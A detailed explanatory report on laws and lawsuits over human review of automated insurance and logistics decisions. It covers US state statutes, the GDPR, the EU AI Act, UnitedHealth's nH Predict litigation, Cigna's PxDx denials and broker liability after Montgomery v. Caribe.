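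If A5494 covers only denials, it will address a practice that auto insurers told NAIC they did not use, and leave out settlement amounts, which many of them use models to determine. A driver offered $1,800 for a $3,000 repair would get no protection from a rule about final denials. Indiana's and Illinois's rules on reduced medical payments would be a better template for that problem.

### How much review is enough

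In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, University of Minnesota law professor Daniel Schwarcz argues that most of the state legislation he has seen would require a human to sign off on an AI's decision without specifying what that means or giving a clear way to tell how much review is enough. He also argues that people tend to become lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests.

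The experiments give some support to the second part of his argument, although automation bias was weaker among experts doing their own work. The first part depends on the statute. For example, a clinician might receive a recommendation to refuse a skin graft, read a software summary that omits the wound measurements, and deny the request within a minute.

Schwarcz's objection fits Georgia's law well. A clinical peer has participated and the software has not overruled anyone, so it is hard to identify a rule that the clinician broke.

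In California and Washington, the clinician has probably violated the law by failing to consider the patient's medical history. To prove this, a regulator would need to know which documents the clinician opened, but neither statute expressly requires insurers to record that. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) restates what insurers must and must not do, but gives no test for an adequate review.

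Iowa law makes it harder for insurers to deny a surgeon's request carelessly. From 2027, the reviewer must be a physician in a similar specialty who is trained to treat the condition, and must sign specific reasons for a denial. The surgeon can demand a conversation within seven business days, and a different specialist must hear any appeal. Software could still draft the reasons, and the law doesn't require the conversation to be with the physician who signed the denial, so the insurer could send someone better prepared.

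Utah's law will require reviewers to exercise independent medical judgment and will bar them from relying solely on a recommendation from another source, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. This is the right standard but also the hardest to check, because when a clinician agrees with the software, their signature doesn't show whether they thought about the case.

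Rules about qualifications are much easier to enforce than rules about attention. The auditors in Oregon could find unqualified decision-makers from the plan's records, but they would have needed far more information to find qualified ones who weren't paying attention.

Audits of outcomes could avoid the problem by examining the decisions instead of the reviewer's state of mind. California and Washington require insurers to periodically review the "performance, use, and outcomes" of their AI, and RISE reports that Colorado will require accuracy audits. But these duties concern the tool, whose accuracy can differ from that of the final decisions. Suppose two insurers' software each recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. The first insurer's clinicians catch 30 of the errors and the second's catch none. Both insurers can report that their software is 95 percent accurate, although the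 second has wrongly denied care to 30 more patients.

Random audits of final denials, like the inspector general's, would reveal the difference. A law that required these audits would not need to set a minimum review time per file, which would waste time on easy cases and might be too short for difficult ones.

Some bills have tried to respond to Schwarcz in other ways. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025) set out the duties of the qualified person who denies a claim and required insurers to keep certain records. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) would have presumed a denial influenced by AI to be invalid unless the insurer could document independent clinical judgment. This would have given insurers a strong reason to record what their reviewers read, because they could not defend a denial without that record. PYMNTS reports that the Louisiana bill failed.

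### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. His administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place.

Federal efforts to challenge state AI laws had produced limited results by July 2026. Manatt Health reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination, and that a federal court paused enforcement of the law in April. Colorado then replaced it with a much narrower law, which largely exempts health insurers and other organizations covered by federal medical privacy rules. The Justice Department had taken no other action. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws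 on the development of AI models.

Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the executive order would probably succeed, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance law some additional protection, since a federal statute generally does not displace it unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still pass such a statute for AI.

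Even then, some of the protection might survive. A rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care doesn't need to mention AI, and California had one before it passed SB 1120. The provisions on disclosure and software audits would be at greater risk. A bill like the current draft, which is aimed at model development, would probably affect neither kind of rule.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

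The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across industries since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large insurance claim or ending a driver's contract would normally have such effects. The right belongs to individuals, so it can protect a self-employed driver but not a trucking company that a broker's software has blocked.

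A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For many claims, the GDPR therefore works more like a right of appeal than like the prior review that US states require. The conditions are stricter for health data, usually requiring explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

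Germany has used the second exception in Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which permits fully automated decisions on insurance claims that grant what the person asked for. It also permits some automated refusals based on binding fee schedules for medical treatment, provided that the person can obtain human intervention.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human signature. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This answers part of Schwarcz's objection, although a regulator still has to find out what the reviewer did. Companies that violate the article can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm.

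### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

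The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sends fraud scores to insurers. If adjusters refuse nearly every claim with a score above 80, the vendor may have made the decision under Article 22, even though an adjuster signed each letter. The vendor would then need to fall within one of the exceptions and offer the required safeguards. An insurer's override records would be important evidence, because adjusters who regularly pay high-scoring claims after investigating them rely on the score much less.

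The ruling leaves open a wide range of cases in which an automated output only partly influences the reviewer. In the pension experiment described earlier, people moved part of the way toward the advice they saw. An adjuster might respond to a suggested settlement in the same way, and future cases will have to decide whether that counts as drawing "strongly" on it.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

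The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties only to uses that it lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling claims for private insurers. A system that decides whether to pay for spoiled food, a dented car or a private patient's operation is therefore not high-risk on that ground alone. Public health coverage may be treated differently, because the list also includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and healthcare services.

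Software that sets a health insurance premium triggers the EU AI Act's oversight duties, while software that recommends refusing to pay for cancer treatment may not. Claims software is still subject to the GDPR and insurance law. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, also said in an August 2025 opinion that it expects insurers to provide proportionate human oversight of AI systems that are not high-risk.

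The list covers more of the decisions about workers in logistics. It includes systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating performance, and for assigning tasks based on a person's behavior or characteristics. Software that gives the best routes to the highest-rated drivers would qualify, but software that routes a truck without considering who is driving generally would not. A separate EU directive covers people who work through digital platforms.

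Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model despite a warning.

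Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. They must inform people affected by decisions made with most of the listed systems, and Article 86 entitles those people to an explanation if the decision significantly harms them. Breaking these deployer duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

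These duties come closer than most US laws to meeting the conditions for a responsible reviewer, because they cover training and support as well as credentials. They do not limit a reviewer's workload, but a company that allows four minutes for a file that needs twenty would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for an employment or insurance dispute that reaches court years later.

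None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They apply from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its version of Article 22 from February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell the person affected about the decision and allow that person to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

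The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. A British motor insurer could let an AI agent refuse a claim for a damaged door, provided the driver can then get a person to reconsider. Putting an adjuster in the process frees the insurer from the duties that apply to solely automated decisions only if the adjuster makes a real contribution to the decision.

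## Insurance lawsuits and investigations over automated denials

A clinician's signature on a denial does not show who made the decision, and few laws require insurers to keep records that do. Lawsuits can force insurers to hand over internal documents and let lawyers question their reviewers. Class actions against UnitedHealth and Cigna are now doing this, but neither has reached trial. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case is only assuming that the allegations are true, so the rulings so far do not establish that either insurer broke its promises.

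### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and needed rehabilitation. His UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying after about 19 days. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices, but UnitedHealth Group acknowledges in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial. The company denies that software made the decision.

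Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 and concerns nH Predict, a model from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million other patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should be discharged. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the model also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will get and what help they will need at home.

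These estimates describe what usually happens to similar patients, but Medicare coverage depends on whether this particular patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. A patient who develops an infection on day 12 may need to stay much longer than similar patients did. If some earlier patients went home because an insurer stopped paying, the model's training data may also include stays that were too short.

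The two sides disagree about nearly everything that happens after the software makes its estimate.

| Issue | What the patients allege | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the estimate | It dictates when coverage ends | It helps staff plan care and schedule reviews |
| Staff who depart from it | Managers discipline or fire them | Denied |
| Target for staff | Keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted days | Denied |
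| Access to the report | Staff refuse to share it and call it proprietary | Facilities, patients and families receive its information |

The alleged target matters most for reviewers. If nH Predict estimates a stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours, so an employee who had to meet the target for every patient would have almost no discretion. A target for the average stay would leave more room, but employees would have to offset a longer stay for one patient with shorter stays for others. Potter attributes the target to internal naviHealth documents from 2023, which the health news site STAT reported on. UnitedHealth denies the whole paragraph of the complaint that contains this allegation but does not explain what targets, if any, it set.

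### Who decides at naviHealth

UnitedHealth supports its account with sworn statements from two naviHealth managers. About 460 clinicians review requests for admission to a facility, and about 1,500 care coordinators follow patients already there. Most are nurses or therapists. As at many health insurers, these staff can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training in the job.

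There are about 16 nurses and therapists for each physician. If each of them referred one case a day, a physician working eight hours would have 30 minutes per case. If they referred five each, the physician would have six minutes per case. The managers' statements don't include the number of referrals or the time physicians spend on them, which would be more informative than the length of their training.

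UnitedHealth says its physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Even if that is true, the software can affect who loses coverage. Coordinators choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies, but they use the software to help set those dates. Coverage can end at each check. If every check had a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending it, a patient checked four times would face a risk of about 19 percent. A short prediction could therefore harm a patient by leading to more checks, even if the physician never saw the prediction.

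The physicians may also have seen nH Predict reports. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, states under oath that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran a report whenever they referred an admission request to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny such requests, and cite Druga's statement as support. But in the passage they cite, Druga describes the old practice and says only that naviHealth does not currently use the software in these reviews. Elsewhere in the statement, she says, also in the present tense, that the company does not use the reports to deny care. Whether physicians read the reports before 2023, and whether the reports influenced them, is still unresolved.

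The date also creates a difficulty for William Hull, one of the patients, who had a cardiac arrest in June 2023. UnitedHealth admits that it denied his request for skilled nursing care on July 24. If Druga is right, naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests about two months earlier, so Hull's lawyers would need evidence that the software affected his case in some other way or that the practice continued after May.

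### Why the contract claims survived

Federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims against Medicare Advantage insurers. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims for this reason (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing.

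The claims survived because of what UnitedHealth wrote in its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the plan's terms for each member. In it, the company stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim reasoned that a court could check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare law required. In June 2025 he clarified that the patients could sue only over breaches of this document.

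The case is therefore about who made the decision, and only indirectly about whether it was right. If a physician read Lokken's full record, ignored the software and made a bad medical judgment, that might not break the promise. Copying the software's discharge date might break it, even if Lokken was ready to go home. The case is an unusually direct test of whether a physician's signature counts as a decision, but a poor way to find out how many patients lost care they needed.

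The choice of legal claims also affects the possible damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they were promised. They propose the overpayment as one measure of damages and compensation for the breaches as an alternative. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the one for Medicare itself, so the overpayment may be hard to calculate. It may also be small compared with the cost of a year in a nursing home.

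In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. The patients' lawyers objected that the company had known about their theory for years and had missed the deadline by more than a year.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, to begin with the named patients and the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in their cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. In March 2026, her *Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the patients' request for documents.

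The part of Elkins's order most relevant to human review concerns staff incentives. UnitedHealth had agreed to produce its criteria for evaluating medical directors, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. It argued that coordinators' evaluations were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. Elkins ordered it to produce documents going back to November 2017 on how both coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined.

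She was right to include the coordinators, because they control which cases the physicians see. Suppose coordinators refer 20 of every 100 patients and the physicians deny coverage to half of them, which makes 10 denials. If a target for shorter stays then leads coordinators to refer 40, and the physicians, who have no target of their own, deny only 40 percent, the number of denials still rises to 16.

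UnitedHealth must also name the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce documents about how the board oversaw nH Predict. The documents could show whether anyone at the company measured how often physicians disagreed with the software or how often coverage ended on the predicted date. For 300 members of the proposed class, the company must provide the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage. It had previously identified only nine people who trained staff and the medical directors who reviewed the named patients' cases. The larger list lets the patients' lawyers ask many more reviewers how long they spent on a file and what happened when they disagreed with the software.

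The order covers documents from January 2017, more than two years before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, so the lawyers can compare practices before and after. It also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over nH Predict's source code, rules, underlying data or medical guidelines. She also excluded policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, because Druga had sworn that naviHealth does not use the software there and the patients offered no contrary evidence. The code matters less in a contract case about who made the decisions, because such a case depends more on emails, training slides and time records than on how the model weighs a patient's age. But without the underlying data, outside experts will struggle to measure the predictions' accuracy.

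No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians, or whether the named patients may represent everyone in a similar position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026, to request class certification. Fact-gathering ends in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### The 90 percent error rate

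The patients allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a "90% error rate," and news reports and social media posts have often repeated the figure as a fact about the software. Many pages later in the complaint, the patients give their basis for it. They allege "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof, that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. Potter confirms that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and adds that it seems to describe the Medicare Advantage market in general.

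The 90 percent figure is the share of contested denials that were overturned, whether or not nH Predict was used, so it does not measure how well the software predicted the care patients needed. To measure the software's error rate, a researcher would need to compare the predicted length of each stay with an independent judgment of how long the patient needed skilled care. The software might be wrong by a day or two for most patients without causing any denials, if coordinators and physicians corrected for it.

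The complaint combines this figure with a claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That number comes from a KFF analysis of 2021 Marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The appeal rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage was 11.5 percent in 2024. Based on the complaint's two figures, appeals would reverse 180 of every 100,000 denials, compared with about 9,300 across Medicare Advantage.

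The patients also allege that after a successful appeal, UnitedHealth immediately asks for new medical records and starts the process again. The company denies this. A patient's condition can change, so some repeated checks are reasonable. But if the allegation is true, a family could win several appeals and still be unable to plan more than a few days ahead.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), the patients' lawyers cite the report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022.

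This is better evidence than the 90 percent figure, because it covers all denials and comes from an investigation that obtained company records. The increase also followed naviHealth's arrival in July 2019. But the denial rate covers several kinds of care, and naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, so the software can't have directly caused any increase in denials for long-term care hospitals. NaviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and the pandemic changed both the patients leaving hospitals and the rules for approving their care. The Senate's figures support the claim that UnitedHealth became stricter, but they can't show how much of the change came from the software.

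UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that the Senate staff also examined other tools, including a model for authorizing care automatically and a proposed machine learning tool to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use such a tool to have a second physician check doubtful denials before they go out, or to find the patients least likely to appeal. How the insurer used it would depend on what managers told reviewers to do with the flag, so instructions to staff can matter more than a model's design.

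### Cigna's batches of denials

The Cigna case involves a much simpler program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," which applies a fixed rule. For each test or treatment, Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers the procedure acceptable. When a doctor bills for a test and the patient's diagnosis is not on the list for that test, the system flags the claim for denial, and a company physician then signs off.

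In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported, from internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they approved the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 72 doctors. The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully and denied the others almost instantly, but five-minute reviews of just 1,200 claims, or 0.4 percent of the total, would have used up all 100 hours.

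Cost helps explain the practice. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. For a $200 test, the review is worth its cost only if the doctor would correct more than about 6 percent of the denials, even counting the patient's full loss. Cigna could reasonably conclude that a doctor's review isn't worthwhile for some mismatches, such as a billing code that nobody could justify, but its plans promised one.

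Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said that PxDx is simple code-matching technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. That does distinguish PxDx from Lokken's case. But a patient who receives an unexpected bill may avoid the next test, and someone who owes $200 has little reason to spend hours on an appeal.

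Patients filed *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* in a California federal court on July 24, 2023, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims continue, including the argument that Cigna broke plan terms saying a medical director would determine medical necessity. Many of these patients have employer plans, so they rely on ERISA instead of state contract law, but the argument closely resembles the one that survived in Minnesota. According to Potter, Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026. No court has found that the 1.2-second average is accurate or that the reviews were unlawful.

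The two cases suggest that insurers face the most legal risk when they promise more human review than they provide. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI does not help much against such a claim, because a physician who signs a batch of denials without reading them has not decided each case individually, regardless of whether a neural network or a two-column list produced the batch.

### Denials by diagnosis code

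In 2023, the US Department of Labor filed a similar lawsuit against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for self-insured employers. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone and, over several years, had denied all claims for certain urine drug tests without checking whether the tests were medically necessary. UMR later agreed to pay about $20 million to settle the case. The settlement is not a court finding or, by itself, an admission of wrongdoing.

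A diagnosis code can be the wrong basis for a decision, as in emergency care, where the legal test is whether an ordinary, sensible person would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. Suppose a man goes to the hospital with crushing chest pain and turns out to have acid reflux. The final code is for a minor condition, but he was right to go. A reviewer who sees only the code can't apply the test, however much time they have, because his symptoms are recorded in the medical notes.

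In its case, the department could also examine the practice as a whole and seek money for everyone affected, including people who had paid the bill and forgotten about it. To appeal, each patient would have had to discover the problem, gather records and contest a single bill.

### Race and scrutiny at State Farm

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners in Illinois sued the insurer in 2022, alleging that its automated fraud screening leads Black customers to face longer delays and more demands for paperwork before their home insurance claims are paid. Their lawyers relied on a survey of roughly 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black respondents were 39 percent more likely than white respondents to report having to submit extra documents. State Farm denied discriminating. In September 2023, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed some of the claims but allowed one under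 the Fair Housing Act to proceed.

The survey is evidence that Black and white customers were treated differently, but it doesn't establish why. Respondents may have remembered their claims imperfectly or had different kinds of damage, and they could not have known whether software or an adjuster prompted a request. State Farm's records could show whether the software, the adjusters or both contributed to the disparity. The software is contributing if Black customers receive higher fraud scores than white customers for similar damage, and adjusters are contributing if they ask Black customers for more documents than white customers with the same score.

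A law that requires human review of denials would not help in either case. State Farm may eventually pay in full for a damaged roof, but the homeowner could have spent months living under a tarpaulin while sending in receipts.

### Whom the plaintiffs sue

Patients and homeowners in these cases sue companies rather than the people who reviewed their claims. The named defendants in Lokken's case are UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and naviHealth. The complaint also lists 50 unnamed defendants in case others prove responsible, but UnitedHealth says they do not exist. Hundreds of medical directors and coordinators could become witnesses, but none is a named defendant.

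One would expect this in contract claims, since the insurer, rather than a coordinator with a length-of-stay target, made the promise and has the money. It is the opposite of what the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict, at least for legal blame.

The vendor's legal position depends on who owns it. NaviHealth is a defendant in Minnesota, but because it is a UnitedHealth subsidiary, that case does not test whether an independent software company would be liable. *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, comes closer. Potter reports that naviHealth also served Humana, which faces nearly identical allegations about the same tool. Humana is the lead defendant in that case, and its competitor owns the company that supplied the software. If the tool was faulty, Humana might have its own claim against naviHealth, but its members could sue Humana without resolving that claim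 first.

UnitedHealth's shareholders have sued the company's leaders in a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company. In Cohen Milstein's *UnitedHealth Group Derivative Public Complaint* (2026), they allege that the company, with the board's knowledge, found ways around its members' rights to covered care, among other wrongdoing. Such a suit could lead directors to scrutinize claims software more closely, but it would not reimburse families for nursing home bills.

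UnitedHealth's defense could still put the reviewers in an uncomfortable position, because it depends on their having made the decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, as saying that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI." If a jury agrees, UnitedHealth will have kept its promise and could win the contract case, even if many of the denials were medically wrong. The physicians would then be acknowledged as the people who made those denials. Nobody in the case has sued them, and Tunheim has ruled that the court can't examine whether their medical judgments were reasonable.

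## Who is liable for automated logistics decisions

Many people harmed by a logistics decision have no contract with the company that made it, unlike patients and homeowners who sue the insurer that sold them a policy. A motorist hit by a truck never chose the broker that hired the trucking company, and may not know that a broker was involved.

### A crash and the broker that hired the carrier

In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Shawn Montgomery, who was injured in a truck crash, could sue the freight broker as well as the other driver and the carrier. Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer at the side of a road in Illinois when another truck veered off course and hit it. He lost a leg and suffered other permanent injuries. The other driver was working for the carrier Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged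 the load.

Montgomery accused C.H. Robinson of negligent hiring. When the broker chose Caribe Transport, the carrier allegedly had only a "conditional" safety rating from the federal regulator, which had found problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that the broker therefore knew, or should have known, that hiring Caribe was likely to lead to crashes.

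The lower courts rejected Montgomery's negligent-hiring claim against the broker C.H. Robinson without considering whether the company had been careless. A 1994 federal law prevents states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, and the courts held that it also blocked such claims. But the law leaves states their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles." On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this exception covers Montgomery's claim, because the choice of a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. It sent the case back to the lower courts, which have not yet decided whether C.H. Robinson was negligent.

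The ruling matters to injured people partly because a trucking company's insurance may not cover their losses. Federal law sets the minimum coverage for ordinary freight at only $750,000. If a victim's losses come to $5 million and the carrier has minimum coverage and no other money, $4.25 million goes unpaid unless someone else is liable.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the result but called the case close. In his view, brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and hired reputable carriers. Plaintiffs will usually also have to prove proximate cause, meaning that the hiring was closely enough connected to the crash. Kavanaugh accepted that lawsuits and insurance will cost brokers money even when they win, and that consumers will pay some of these costs. However, federal rules require brokers to choose a registered carrier but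 set no real safety standard for the choice, so almost nothing would govern that choice without state lawsuits.

A separate provision of the 1994 law protects brokers on trips within one state and has no safety exception. A broker might therefore be open to a lawsuit over a load from Chicago to Indianapolis but not over one from Chicago to Peoria.

### When software clears or flags a carrier

Neither opinion mentions AI, and no court appears to have applied the ruling to automated carrier selection. Any account of how it would apply is an inference from ordinary negligence law.

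Suppose a broker's software blocks carriers with the worst federal rating, "unsatisfactory," but clears those rated "conditional." An AI agent books a conditional carrier. An employee who could refuse the booking never opens the file, and the carrier's truck later injures someone.

The employee's unused power to overrule the decision would probably not help the broker. The broker chose the rule, could look up the rating, and decided which bookings its staff would see. A plaintiff could argue that the broker designed the screening carelessly or that the employee was careless in not looking. The broker could be liable either way, since an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Its better defense would be that the screening was sound because it used current data and a sensible threshold and included some follow-up on doubtful carriers.

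When American courts decide how much care is reasonable, they often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. For example, if a poorly rated carrier has one serious crash per 100,000 loads, a well-rated carrier has one per 200,000, and each crash causes $5 million of harm, switching to the better carrier prevents $25 of expected harm per load. A $20 check of every load would then barely be worthwhile, even if every check led to a switch. But the broker can check a carrier once and use the result for many loads. If the poorly rated carrier would have hauled 40 loads that year, a single $20 check prevents $1,000 of expected harm, and a broker that skipped it would have trouble explaining why.

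If the software instead flags the carrier and an employee overrides the warning, the log shows that the broker knew about the problem. If the employee called the carrier, learned that it had replaced its maintenance contractor and passed a recent inspection, and wrote this down, the log is good evidence of reasonable care. Montgomery's own lawyer told the court that a broker won't have a problem if it is "asking the hard questions of the carrier." If the employee's note reads "customer needs it today," the log may be the plaintiff's best evidence against the broker.

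A broker whose staff clear 95 of every 100 warnings has a harder problem, because either the warnings are poor or the staff are ignoring good ones. The broker would do better to identify and remove the useless warnings, much as Alibaba changed its packing instructions, than to switch them all off. Without the warnings, it could still be liable for what it should have known, and federal safety ratings are public.

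Health insurers commonly let software approve a request but require a person to deny it. Liability for negligent hiring gives brokers a reason to do the opposite. Wrongly approving a carrier can cost a broker millions of dollars, while wrongly rejecting one usually means paying slightly more for the load, and the rejected carrier will rarely have grounds to sue. A broker may therefore let software reject carriers without human review and have staff check only doubtful approvals. This should protect other people on the road, but it could also shut out small, safe carriers whose records are out of date and who can't appeal as a patient can.

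Law firms are already advising brokers to revisit their selection processes immediately (Hanson Bridgett, 2026) and to keep records (Colodny Fass). More records would help plaintiffs as well as careful brokers.

### Damaged and late cargo

The owner of damaged goods has a much easier case to prove than Montgomery does. Under the Carmack Amendment, a federal law from 1906, the owner of goods shipped between states has to show that the carrier received them in good condition, that they arrived damaged or not at all, and how much was lost. The owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

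The carrier can then avoid liability only by proving both that it was not negligent and that the damage came from one of five causes: an act of God, a public enemy, the shipper, a public authority, or the nature of the goods themselves. In 1964 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a load of melons that had spoiled on a train. A jury found that the railroad had not been negligent, but the railroad still had to pay because it couldn't prove that the melons' own condition was the sole cause.

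Human review makes little difference to whether the carrier is liable. If an AI agent sends a refrigerated truck from Boston to Chicago by a slow route and the fish spoils, the carrier owes the owner for the fish. The result is the same if a dispatcher approved the route, if nobody reviewed it, or if the driver ignored a better suggestion. A carrier that bought faulty routing software may be able to recover money from the vendor, but the owner of the fish doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end to be paid.

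Records of the decision can still matter when the carrier relies on one of the five causes. If the carrier blames a blizzard, the owner can ask what forecast the agent had when it chose the road, and whether the dispatcher saw that forecast. A carrier that ignored a clear warning will struggle to prove that it wasn't negligent. A mistake by the shipper's own software can also shift the loss to the shipper. If the shipper's agent orders a temperature of 12 degrees Celsius when the fish needs 2, the carrier may be able to show that the shipper caused the damage.

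A liable carrier may owe less than the full loss, because a shipper can agree to a cap in return for a lower rate. If 40,000 pounds of fish worth $200,000 were ruined under a cap of $2 per pound, the owner would recover $80,000 from the carrier and would need cargo insurance to cover the other $120,000. A factory that closes for a shift because its parts are late usually can't recover the lost production unless the carrier had reason to foresee it. The shipper and carrier can also waive the Carmack rules in a written contract.

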